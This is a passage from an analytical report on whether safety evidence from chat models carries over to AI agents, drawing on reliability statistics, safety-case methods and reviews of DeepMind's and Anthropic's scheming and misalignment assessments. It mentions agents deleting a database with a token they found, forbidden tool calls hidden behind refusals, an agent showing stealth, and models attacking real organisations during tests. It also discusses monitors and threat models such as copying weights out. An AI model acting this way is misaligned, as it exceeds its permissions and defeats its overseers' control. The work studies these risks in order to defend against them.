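3. **Simulate the real permissions.** A test with a mock "manage domains" tool would have missed that PocketOS's token could also delete its database. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) ran 356 tasks with real tools inside a sealed container, and *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) runs 580 scenarios on frameworks that companies use in production. A team can do something similar with a copy of its own system, dummy data and tokens of the same scope.
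4. **Score actions, and include legitimate tasks.** A final message that refuses may follow a forbidden call. An agent that never uses its tools will also look perfectly safe. When Cartagena and Teixeira encouraged DeepSeek V3.2 to use tools, its safe runs rose from 21% to 50%, largely because it oddly began to call fewer of them.
5. **Decide beforehand what difference reopens the rating.** The limit should depend on the harm. Gringras's margin of 2 points means one more failure in every 50 tasks, which could be fine for clumsy summaries and absurd for deleted databases.

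Suppose a team runs 1,000 items both in chat and with the agent, and has decided to reopen the rating unless it can rule out an increase of 2 points.

| | Agent passes | Agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Chat passes** | 940 | 25 |
| **Chat fails** | 15 | 20 |

The failure rate is 3.5% in chat and 4.5% for the agent, an increase of 1 point. Only the 40 items whose result changed carry information about the difference. With b = 25 changes for the worse, c = 15 for the better and n = 1,000 items, the 95% interval is approximately:

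(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = 1.0 ± 1.2 points

The increase could be anything from −0.2 to 2.2 points. The team's own rule requires it to reopen the rating, because an increase of more than 2 points is still possible. A team that looked only for a statistically significant difference would find none and might keep the old rating.

If the team ran 4,000 items and the same proportions held, the interval would narrow to 0.4–1.6 points. The agent would then be measurably worse than the chat model but within the limit, so the team could carry the failure rate over. The team would still have to rate the severity and controllability of those failures again.

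## Using a record from one setting as evidence in another

Paired tests cost money, and a company that wants to reuse a component may already have a record of years of operation without a serious failure, which looks more convincing. Engineers call an argument from such a record **proven in use**. It can justify using a component in a safety system even if the maker didn't follow the relevant safety standard during development.

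### What IEC 61508 requires

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic control systems, including their software. Its safety integrity levels run from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest, and play much the same role as the car industry's ASILs. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) lists the minimum evidence users need for a proven-in-use claim: failure data that separate dangerous failures from safe ones, a record of hours in use and firmware versions, evidence of the maker's quality management, and evidence that the earlier application is "clearly comparable".

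Sources differ on how closely the standard requires the system and its conditions to match those in the record. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) write in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that the standard accepts only an identical system under identical conditions, which they consider too strict. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a guide from the chip maker Analog Devices, cites a clause that allows differences but requires an analysis of their impact. Under either reading, the record alone can't justify a change of setting.

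The standard also sets a minimum amount of experience. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting that chance to 5% gives the time needed for 95% confidence:

T = ln(20) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

SIL 2 covers failure rates from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million per hour. The standard's table uses the stricter end, so a SIL 2 claim needs about 30 million failure-free hours, the equivalent of roughly 3,400 devices running for a year. ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence, which would reduce this to 12 million hours at the same failure rate.

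### Why a constant rate makes sense for software

Software failures can have a rate even though software doesn't wear out and normally produces the same result every time it receives the same sequence of inputs. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, explain that the randomness comes from outside the software. A small fraction of the possible input sequences lead to a wrong result, and one of them occurs now and then in use.

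If Xᵢ(t) is the number of failures from fault i up to time t, the total is X(t) = ΣXᵢ(t). A theorem by Grigelionis shows that if many faults contribute, each rarely and independently of the others, the total approaches a Poisson process, in which failures occur at a constant average rate and the number in one period doesn't affect the number in the next. The result resembles the central limit theorem, in which the sum of many small independent effects approaches a normal distribution.

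For this to work, the inputs have to trigger faults randomly, the pattern of use has to stay steady, and the system has to restart after a failure. Schäbe and Braband derive three requirements for the record:

1. The environment must be representative, and the components must be similar. A component with a bug fix usually counts as a different component.
2. Users must be able to observe every failure and must record all of them.
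3. They must record all the time in use, including when a unit goes out of service.

Schäbe and Braband estimate that the Therac-25 machines ran for about 50,000 hours without failure before the first overdose, apparently counting each treatment as an hour. Even the least strict SIL 1 target would have required 300,000 hours. The older Therac-20 would have failed the second requirement however long it ran, because nobody recorded its blown fuses as software failures.

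### The same component with a different mix of inputs

Bug fixes and missing reports are fairly easy to check for. A change in the operational profile, the share of each kind of input that a system meets, is easier to miss. If kind i makes up a share pᵢ of the inputs and the component fails on a fraction qᵢ of them, the overall failure probability per demand (each occasion on which the component has to act) is:

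Q = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₘqₘ

Suppose a component fails on 1 in 100,000 common inputs and 1 in 20 rare ones.

| | Rare inputs are 0.1% of use | Rare inputs are 20% of use |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on common inputs | 0.999 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00001 | 0.8 × 0.00001 = 0.000008 |
| Failures on rare inputs | 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 |
| **Total per demand** | **about 0.00006** | **about 0.01** |

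The failure probability rises about 167-fold, from 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 100, although the component is the same. Even in the first setting, rare inputs cause five-sixths of the failures.

The mix of cases matters just as much in testing. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. At Germany's actual ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7%, which either tester could have calculated by reweighting their results.

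This is a good reason to store test results separately for each kind of input. When the setting changes, an engineer can put the new shares into the formula without repeating every test. But the result is only as accurate as the failure rates used, and the rate for rare inputs usually comes from very few cases.

### How little a clean record shows about rare inputs

Suppose the component handles 10,000 demands without failing. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the rate q at which it would still have a 5% chance of completing all the demands without failing. Solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 for n = 10,000 demands gives a bound of about 0.0003, or 3 failures in 10,000 demands.

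If only 10 of those demands were of the rare kind, however, the bound for that kind is:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

So the record can't rule out a failure rate of 26% on rare inputs. The component in the table, which fails on 5% of them, would handle 10 rare demands without a failure about 60% of the time, and all 10,000 demands without a failure about 54% of the time.

In a new setting where rare inputs make up 20% of use, the record supports an overall bound no better than about 5% (0.2 × 0.26), more than 170 times the bound in the old setting. If someone can produce the rare inputs on purpose, 299 clean tests on them would bring the bound for those inputs down to 1%. Waiting for 299 of them to turn up in the old setting would take about 300,000 demands.

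### Methods for carrying a bound to a new setting

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, doubted that anyone could make such a transfer. Nobody knew how to measure how demanding an environment was for software, so nobody could test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. They also showed how little a clean record proves without a change of setting. For an observer with no earlier beliefs about the failure rate, the chance of surviving another t hours after t₀ clean hours is:

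t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, this gives a 50% chance of another 1,000 and only a 9% chance of another 10,000.

A transfer is possible if engineers can divide the inputs into kinds and count the tests of each. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, derived a simple upper bound for any new mix. If kind i had nᵢ clean tests and makes up a share pᵢ of the new use, then with 95% confidence:

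Q ≤ (largest pᵢ ÷ nᵢ) × ln(20)

The kind of use with the fewest tests relative to its new share sets the bound, so extra tests of the other kinds don't help. In one example, there are 3,000 clean tests, but only 6 cover the rarest kind. The bound is 0.001 while that kind makes up 0.2% of use. If its share rises to 10.2%, the simple formula gives a bound of 0.051 and an exact calculation gives 0.040, about 40 times the original. Adding 300 tests of that kind lowers the worst case to 0.0022. Adding 300 tests of every kind keeps the original bound even if any one kind's share rises by 10 percentage points.

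The method assumes that no test failed, that the testers would have noticed any failure, that the tests were independent, and that the failure rate within each kind of input stays the same. Whether the last assumption holds depends on how finely engineers divide the inputs. Treating all trajectory data as one kind would have hidden the difference between Ariane 4 and Ariane 5.

An earlier method had more trouble with such cases. Bishop's *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002) adjusts a bound on a program's failure rate using how often each piece of code runs, rather than the kinds of input it receives. For a reactor shutdown program tested on inputs mostly near the middle of their range, the bound rose by a factor of about 346 when the inputs in use were mostly near the extremes. When testing covered the range evenly, the bound rose by at most 21% under the patterns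 of use Bishop tried.

Bishop's method assumes that each fault sits in one piece of code and causes failures in proportion to how often that code runs. It also assumes that faults are equally likely in every line. He acknowledges that dangerous values can become more common without the code running more often, as happened on Ariane 5. The method would probably also be of little use for language models, because a model runs much the same code whatever the input is about.

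Salako and colleagues developed a method for cases where engineers can't count the kinds of input but have good reason to think that the new setting is no harder than the old one. In their example, a driverless car moves from city A to city B, and an assessor wants to be 95% confident that it causes fewer than one fatal event per 100 million miles in city B, roughly the US rate for human drivers. The assessor starts out 90% confident that the car meets a goal 100 times stricter in each city. Without a record from city A, the car would need to drive about 75.5 million fatality-free miles in city B.

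If the assessor is also 95% confident that city B is no more dangerous for the car than city A, the formula shows that 460 million clean miles in A would cut the miles required in B to about 17 million. At 80% confidence, the miles in A no longer help. Surprisingly, too many clean miles in A can raise the requirement in B, which rises to almost 90 million miles with 7.55 billion clean miles in A.

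This happens because the method uses the worst case for anything the assessor hasn't specified. The enormous record makes it likely that the car is almost perfectly safe in A, but the assessor hasn't specified how safe it would then be in B. To benefit from such a record, the assessor needs evidence of how the car's safety in A relates to its safety in B, which more miles in A can't provide.

A record from one setting is safest to use as evidence in an easier one. If the inputs that cause most failures were a larger share of the total in the old setting, and the failure rate for each kind of input stays the same, the overall rate will fall. An agent that starts reading strangers' emails after a period of chat with few problems is moving from an easier setting to a harder one.

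### Errors over long tasks

A chat record may count errors per answer, while the user of an agent cares whether the whole task succeeds. If each step has an error probability e and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one error in n steps is:

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

A record of per-answer accuracy that looks excellent in chat can be far too weak for a long task. A 1% error rate per step gives about a 39% chance of at least one error in 50 steps and 87% in 200. Keeping that chance below 1% over 50 steps requires an error rate of about 1 in 5,000 per step.

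These figures assume that nothing corrects the errors. If a check after each step catches and repairs 80% of them, the chance of an uncorrected error in 50 steps falls from 39% to about 10%. Tests that fail with a clear message can provide this check for a coding agent, but there may be no such check on whether an email went to the right person.

The 39% can be too high or too low if errors aren't independent. Suppose the agent makes errors at half the steps in 2% of tasks and none in the rest. The average is still 1% per step, but only about 2% of tasks contain an error, and those contain about 25 each. A developer who knew only the average would expect many tasks with small problems and might miss the few that go badly wrong.

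Errors can also cause other errors, as when an agent saves an invented fact and relies on it later. This makes a failed task worse but doesn't change the chance of the first error. If the measured 1% includes these follow-on errors, the rate of first errors is lower, and 39% is too high an estimate of the share of tasks that go wrong. But later steps may be harder because the agent has more text to keep track of. If the error rate rises steadily from 1% at the first step to 3% at the fiftieth, the chance of at least one error is about 64%, and a record of short chats would not show the increase.

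A clean record is also weaker evidence if the demands weren't independent. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a nuclear protection system normally resets after each shutdown, so every demand starts from the same state. An agent with a memory carries information from one demand to the next, and one user may ask nearly the same question many times. In the extreme case, if 10,000 demands are really 100 different ones repeated 100 times each, the bound on the failure probability is about 3%, not 0.03%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) provides bounds that let assessors who doubt their tests are independent use the record without assuming independence.

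### Can chat records support claims about agents?

The best argument for using chat records is that there are so many of them. If a developer has 100 million conversations, a kind of input that appears once in 100,000 will appear about 1,000 times. If none of those 1,000 cases shows a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for that kind of input is about 0.3%. Few developers could write that many realistic tests for every unusual input.

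Both products may also use the same model. If an agent's job includes a task that people already give the chatbot, such as summarising a customer's complaint, discarding the chat results would waste relevant evidence. Gringras's results for scaffolds that kept the question whole give some support for this.

Failures in chat are more informative than successes. If a model follows instructions planted in text that a user pastes into chat, a developer should assume that it can do the same as an agent until tests show otherwise. A chat record with no such failures may only mean that hardly anyone pasted in text containing planted instructions.

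One argument against using a chat record as evidence about an agent is that agents receive inputs that chat rarely contains, such as error messages from tools, long lists of files and their own earlier notes. Bishop and Povyakalo's method assumes that a system might fail on every input of an untested kind. If 2% of an agent's inputs are of a completely new kind, then no amount of chat data can support a claim that its overall failure rate is below 2%.

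A model may also fail at a different rate on familiar inputs when it has tools. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiments, GPT-5.2 made forbidden tool calls alongside many of its refusals. A chat record couldn't contain those calls, so the refusals would all count as successes.

Many chat failures never reach the record. A user who spots a wrong date usually just corrects it, and one who doesn't spot it has nothing to report. Complaints therefore give a poor estimate of how often the model is wrong. A developer can get much better evidence by having people check a random sample of conversations, though the sample's size limits how much it can show. A hundred million unchecked conversations with no reported harm mostly show that the model and its users together rarely caused harm that anyone reported.

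Model updates are another problem. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) notes that a proven-in-use argument requires exactly the same software and processor chip over a long period, which conflicts with retraining a model to improve it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) is less strict. It accepts field data as evidence but asks for recent, authentic records traceable to a version of the system. A developer who replaces the model every few months might meet that standard, but would have little time to build a long record for any one version.

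On balance, chat data can support a narrow claim about inputs that an agent shares with the chatbot, provided that people have checked the answers and a paired test has shown that the failure rate carries over. It can't support a claim that the agent acts safely. Suppose a company has 100,000 checked chat answers without an error and wants 95% confidence that its new support agent fails on fewer than 1% of inputs. Bishop and Povyakalo's formula gives the number of clean cases needed for each kind:

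| Kind of input | Share of the agent's inputs | Clean cases needed | Already covered by chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer questions | 70% | 210 | 210 |
| Database results | 25% | 75 | 0 |
| Error messages from tools | 5% | 15 | 0 |

The chat record saves the company 210 of the 300 tests, so it still has to run 90 on the agent itself. The other 99,790 answers in the record make no difference to this claim. A stricter target of 0.1% would require 900 tests on the agent, with the chat record covering the other 2,100. Even then, the 0.1% bound applies to each input, so if the failure rate were that high at every step, about 5% of 50-step tasks would still contain an error.

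## Making the safety argument for a reused component

The company in that example could use its 300 clean cases to argue that its support agent rarely fails. It would still have to argue that a failure does little harm, that somebody would catch it in time, and that the agent can't reach systems it shouldn't touch. A safety case brings these claims together. Some of them may come from a supplier's safety case, written for a different setting, and the company has to work out how much of that argument it can reuse.

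### How a safety case states its context

Engineers often draw safety cases in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A diagram starts with a top claim, splits it into smaller claims and ends in evidence such as test results. A safety case is a type of assurance case, which the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines as an argument that a system will work as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment".

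GSN has a separate symbol for attaching context to a claim. *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) lists what the context may cover: how people will use the system, which other systems it connects to, how long and how often it runs, and how much risk counts as tolerable. Without these details, nobody can check the claim that "the system is acceptably safe".

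Kelly wrote about aircraft whose functions share a set of computers and can move between them. Ten functions that can each run on any of four computers can be arranged in about a million ways (4^10). Nobody could write a safety case for each arrangement, and a case for only one would waste the flexibility of the design. Kelly proposed dividing the argument into modules that match the parts of the system.

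Each module has a published interface that lists the claims the module supports, the evidence and context behind them, the claims that still need support, and anything borrowed from other modules. GSN's term for a borrowed claim is an "away goal". In Kelly's example, an argument about software relies on an effective hardware interlock, and the argument for the interlock is in the hardware module. If the Therac-20's software had had such a module, its interface would have listed "hardware blocks a mismatched beam" as a borrowed claim. Anyone reusing the module for the Therac-25 would have had to check the new machine for the same protection, which it lacked.

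Two modules fit together if one supports the claims that the other requires, and if their evidence and context don't conflict. A context conflict is easier to miss than an unsupported claim. A braking module tested on dry roads might supply the stopping distance that a vehicle module requires, yet the combination would be wrong for a car sold in northern Norway, where roads ice over in winter. Engineers can record how modules fit together in a separate contract module, as *ACCESS* (2024) describes.

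Bate and Kelly (2003) point out that modular arguments also need an architecture designed for properties such as independence, because engineers can't argue about two parts separately if one can disturb the other. Agents that share a machine and credentials have little of this independence.

### A change of context as a defeater

A defeater is a specific doubt that would undermine a claim if true, and engineers often phrase it as an "unless" clause. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters from six published safety arguments into seven groups. One group, contextual defeaters, covers assumptions that don't hold where the system operates. For example, a drone's battery is adequate for its mission unless the wind is stronger than expected. Another group covers faulty reasoning, such as arguing that a quadrotor will complete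 a mission because a fixed-wing drone did. Careless reuse can involve both, when the setting has changed and someone treats its resemblance to the old one as proof that the component is safe. The sample is small, so the groups may not cover AI systems well.

The shop that summarises customer emails with a language model illustrates a contextual defeater. Before a developer connected the summaries to the old refund script, the shop could have argued its case with three claims, in a stated context of 2,000 emails a day and summaries that only staff acted on.

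| Claim | Support before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Top claim:** wrong order numbers cost the shop at most about 10 minutes of staff time a day | The two claims below | False |
| **Error rate:** at most 10 summaries a day contain a wrong number | Tests on the shop's emails | Still true |
| **Human check:** staff open the original email before acting, and lose about a minute per error | An away goal from the support team's module | False for refunds |

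The defeater is "unless a program acts on the order number". When a program does, the error rate stays the same but no person checks the number, so the top claim no longer holds. Testing the model again would not help, because the tests support the claim about the error rate, the only one that is still true.

Disabling the script would make the claim about the human check true again. If the script instead confirmed that the order belongs to the sender, the top claim would still have to allow for an occasional wrong refund, because a wrong order number might point to another order by the same customer. Alternatively, the shop could exclude refunds from this safety case and write a separate one for them.

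Tools can help trace the damage to a safety argument. *OntoGSN* (2025) describes software that can mark part of an argument as "in doubt", which prompts someone to check it, or "defeated", which requires a revision of everything connected to it. Someone still has to notice the new context first. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record for each defeater that includes the operating context in which it applies and the events that should prompt a new review. They note that existing methods for automatically updating safety cases need triggers set in advance and don't handle changes of context.

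Checking a safety case by hand is slow. In *I came, I saw, I certified*, Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues (2024) quote the rule that a system's safety must be assured again when its operating context changes. They also mention a 200-page preliminary safety case for tracking traffic on airport surfaces. With a good interface, an engineer can see which of those pages to check.

### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

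In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which here means that a model secretly pursues aims its developer didn't intend. DeepMind didn't try to prove that Gemini 2.5 Pro had good aims. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm even if its aims were bad:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to hide its actions as well as the most capable humans can. It would also need at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows about its own deployment and oversight and can use that knowledge.
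2. Judging by its results on test tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

An argument like this looks ideal for reuse. If a model lacks an ability, it presumably lacks it wherever a customer installs it.

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the case and published their findings in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Many of their findings concern missing context and closely match Kelly's list.

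| Context | In DeepMind's case | The reviewers' finding |
|---|---|---|
| System | An "AI model" | Unclear whether this includes the scaffold, memory, tools and guardrails |
| Setting | "Internal deployment" | Could mean Google DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees; no details of which teams or what oversight |
| Harm | "Severe harm" | No threshold, so the reviewers chose one: more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties |
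| Duration | "Immediate successors" within four months | An informal limit, with no measurable condition that would end it |

The argument doesn't define the system it covers, which is probably the most serious gap for anyone who wants to reuse it. The reviewers modelled a realistic deployment with eleven components, and DeepMind tested only the language model at its centre. System prompts, stored notes and tool results can give a model knowledge about its situation that it didn't show in a short test. Even if DeepMind is right about the model, its conclusion could therefore be wrong for an agent built on it.

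The safety argument is hard to rate when the deployment setting is unclear. The reviewers applied the car industry's three factors and found that severity was high, controllability was uncertain, and exposure could be high if Google used the model in products such as Search and Android. A model with those ratings needs much stronger evidence than a tool for one small team would.

DeepMind had written elsewhere that society, not the company, should decide what counts as severe harm. The reviewers answered that a safety case must still state the scale of harm it covers. They have the better argument, since a company can choose a figure for one safety case without settling the question for everyone else.

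The reviewers also questioned the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need the same skill. The reviewers cited Knight Capital's trading loss and the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a security company's faulty update disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. These cases show that a single accepted change can cause enormous damage, which suggests that access may matter as much as stealth. Both were accidents, however, so they don't show that a scheming model could succeed without hiding.

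The reviewers viewed the tests themselves more favorably. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did poorly on such tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in deployment.

The reviewers held DeepMind's case to the standard of a release decision, but they couldn't tell whether the company had used it to approve a release or meant it as research. Some of the gaps would matter much less in a research paper. Internal documents may fill others, since the reviewers had limited contact with DeepMind. They also called the case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a frontier model, and DeepMind had listed several defeaters itself.

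### A robot maker tries to reuse the case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to use DeepMind's argument as a component safety case in a role-played exercise, published in August 2026 as *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. A team of four spent 12 weeks acting as the safety experts and decision-makers of RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work beside people in places such as car factories. RobotCorp's chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Barrett had also led the review of DeepMind's case, so the exercise doesn't independently confirm that review's findings.

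The claim didn't transfer, for three reasons:

- **Setting:** DeepMind had argued about use inside Google and assumed Google's oversight. As Barrett and colleagues put it, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment".
- **Harm:** RobotCorp's limit on financial harm was $10 million, a hundredth of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. A model that can't cause a billion-dollar loss might still cause a $50 million one, or injure a factory worker.
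- **Open doubts:** neither DeepMind nor the reviewers had resolved the known defeaters.

The team also argued that DeepMind had written the wrong kind of case, because it depended on Google's oversight. An inability argument should hold without supervision. If it relies on supervision, it is a control argument, and the customer has to supply that supervision.

RobotCorp's team then narrowed the proposal from general use across the company to a coding agent for product developers. The team could not justify deploying even that, so the decision became whether to pay for more safety controls and tests, and deployment was left for a later decision.

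The team also redesigned the system to include limits on the robot's physical output that the agent's code can't override, and a safety monitor that doesn't depend on the agent's software. Every code change must match an approved requirement and pass several automated checks that the agent can't alter. Two people review safety-relevant changes, at first without seeing the agent's explanation. If the company confirms scheming, it suspends the agent and removes the agent's code from every product build until someone rechecks it.

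The draft case also limits its claim to three months and a particular combination of model version, scaffold and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may propose code but can't merge it until it passes the tests again. PocketOS's agent gained an unexpected permission when it found a token in a file. A rule like this would help with such a change only if someone noticed it.

The top claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm is below 1 in 10,000 over the three months. The team divided that risk among its causes:

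| Cause | Share of the risk | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| The agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Partly developed |

So the team developed an argument for only a quarter of the permitted risk. They left out ordinary mistakes, which may well be the more common danger, although the physical limits would help with those too. They gave no basis for the figure of 1 in 10,000 and had gathered no evidence that the new code controls work. The exercise shows how an integrator might discover that a supplier's claim doesn't fit and what it might do next, but not whether the redesigned system would be safe or whether a real company under deadline pressure would be as patient.

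### What a component safety case would contain

Barrett and colleagues call on AI developers to publish component safety cases that customers can build on. They recommend three kinds of content:

- the conditions under which the claims hold, and what the integrator must do to meet them;
- the known ways the model can fail, with information about how likely they are;
- test results that help an integrator judge how capable an opponent its controls must withstand, tied to an identified configuration.

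The conditions would serve the same purpose as assumptions of use in the car industry. Similarly, makers of general industrial equipment supply a safety manual with components that comply with IEC 61508, and the railway standard EN 50129 has "safety application conditions".

An entry for a coding agent might read as follows (the figures are invented): "In repositories that only employees can edit, version 3.1 with the standard scaffold attempts an unauthorised deletion in at most 1 in 2,000 tasks. The integrator must block deletions with a control outside the model." Estimating how often an unauthorised deletion would get through requires figures from both companies. If the integrator's block fails once in 100 attempts and the two kinds of failure are independent, it would happen about once in 200,000 tasks.

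The supplier also sees a risk that its customers don't. If 10,000 companies each met RobotCorp's target exactly, unacceptable harm could be expected at one or another of them about every three months.

Suppliers have reasons to hesitate to share safety evidence. A list of failures can help attackers, a precise guarantee might create legal liability, and a new model every few months would make much of the evidence obsolete. They could share the sensitive parts only with customers or trusted reviewers, but keeping the evidence up to date would still be expensive.

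### A critique from safety engineering

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a more basic objection to safety cases for frontier AI. In industries such as aviation, engineers start a safety case early in the design and maintain it until the system retires. They begin with the hazards and record what they did about each one. Most of the frontier AI work concentrates on release and argues that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing bad enough to prevent it. An aircraft engine is safe mainly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, although they also test it against bird strikes.

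They also object to high harm thresholds, questioning why a badly specified goal should count as a hazard only once the damage reaches billions of dollars. RobotCorp's team faced the same problem from the customer's side.

They also criticize a proposal for separate safety cases for stages of development, such as pretraining, arguing that the stages affect each other and need to be assessed together. This warning is fair, though Kelly's modules also divide an argument into parts. His method deals with the problem by making each module's context explicit, so that someone can check whether the modules are consistent.

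Developers and the researchers who work with them have a reasonable reply. Feakins and colleagues quote an influential framework in which Clymer and others chose to focus on deployment decisions and said that developers could adapt it to decisions about further training. Someone has to decide whether to release a model. An inability argument is also easier to make than a proof that the model's aims are good. And as the critics acknowledge, frontier AI lacks the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements, so a conventional safety case would be difficult to write. Google DeepMind and Anthropic include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

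Some AI safety researchers doubt the safety case format itself. Greenblatt argues that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues think this criticism applies to documents that merely confirm a decision, which safety engineers call "paper safety", and that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development.

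For a reused component, the work after release probably matters most. RobotCorp can learn little about its own permissions from records of how a developer filtered training data, but continued monitoring can reveal uses that nobody had in mind when the developer wrote the safety case.

### Can a component be safe on its own?

Leveson concluded from the Therac-25 accidents that safety is a property of the whole system. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this idea to AI in a 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. A model writing a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they argue that defences against misuse should lie mainly outside the model.

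The accidents support this view. The same bug blew fuses in one radiation machine and killed people in another, and an angle-of-attack sensor became far more dangerous once MCAS used its readings. But an integrator who took the principle too literally would have nothing to reuse. The wheel loaders' supplier could state how accurately the arm would stop if the angle sensor was good enough. This was true for both the small loader and the giant one, and only the harm from a wrong movement differed.

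Car and railway engineers can claim that a component is safe under stated conditions, but the integrator remains responsible for the safety of the whole system. A written limit on horizontal bias might have prevented the Ariane 5 failure. But a written condition isn't enough if nothing enforces it. Tesla's software let the driver near Williston ignore the manual's restriction on which roads it could be used on.

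Some conditions are especially hard to meet when the component is a language model. A company can ensure that an agent's token can't delete data, but it's nearly impossible to guarantee that an agent with an inbox will read no hostile text. Conditional safety claims are likely to work best when they depend on permissions and least well when they depend on inputs.

Supporters of inability arguments say that a sufficiently weak model can't do serious harm in any setting, so the integrator wouldn't need any conditions. Barrett and colleagues agree that such a case would be very useful to customers if it made no assumptions about oversight. The argument is strongest when the harm requires rare skill that the model would have to supply. Even then, the skill might come from elsewhere. Jones and colleagues, for example, paired a weak model with a stronger one that did the difficult steps.

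Much serious harm requires no rare skill. Knight Capital's forgotten trading function had no intelligence, and PocketOS's agent needed only one command and a token with excessive permissions. A claim that a component is unable to scheme doesn't rule out such harm, so it can't show that the component is safe in every deployment.

Barrett and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop working for the most capable models, and they point to the stealth and situational awareness that an OpenAI agent displayed in a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A supplier could argue instead that its model is aligned and therefore safe in any deployment, but the team knew of no component case that made this argument. For now, a company in RobotCorp's position has to design its own controls and prove that they work.

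## How AI companies rate known misbehaviour in their own models

AI developers are in much the same position as RobotCorp. They use new models to write code and run experiments before customers get access, and they test dangerous abilities with the usual safeguards switched off. A weakness that deserves a low rating in the public product may deserve a higher one inside the company. Anthropic publishes ratings that cover both settings, and in August 2026 it raised one of those ratings after its models attacked real organisations during tests.

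### Anthropic's argument for a low rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the company's models as of 15 July and includes a chapter on misalignment. Roughly, a model is misaligned in a given situation if its internal workings could affect its output and a reasonable person who fully understood them would find them unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic counts a particular form and degree of misalignment as known if there is reason to think it probably exists.

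Anthropic adds up the risk from known and unknown kinds of misalignment. Each kind contributes:

P(it occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that nothing prevents

The second and third terms closely resemble severity and controllability. thezvi objects that the formula is true by definition and hard to use, because nobody knows how to measure its terms. But the formula still shows that losing a safeguard can multiply the expected harm even if the model stays the same, as it can when a driver stops watching the road.

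Anthropic argues that the known misalignment in its models has low expected harm and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Much of this argument depends on the models being bad at hiding misbehaviour. They reason poorly without writing their reasoning down, tend to mention in writing what they are doing, and struggle to disguise their actions. A model that tried to cause a catastrophe would therefore probably reveal what it was doing at least once.

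Anthropic's listed safeguards include automated monitoring of transcripts, protection of the model's weights, human review of code changes, and classifiers that block dangerous actions in internal use. They also include sandboxing (running the model in a sealed environment) during training and evaluations.

The rating covers only catastrophic harm. Anthropic considers eight ways a model could cause it, such as secretly doing poor safety research, poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself outside the company. Sloppy code and honest mistakes don't count, so a customer that mainly worries about a deleted database learns little from a low rating.

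Anthropic names four main doubts that could undermine the result, none of which concerns a sandbox that someone has left open. The models might be better at hiding than Anthropic thinks, in which case several of the other claims would fail too. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger. They might recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks. Some misalignment that appears only in narrow conditions might be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

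The claims together support a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

### The incidents

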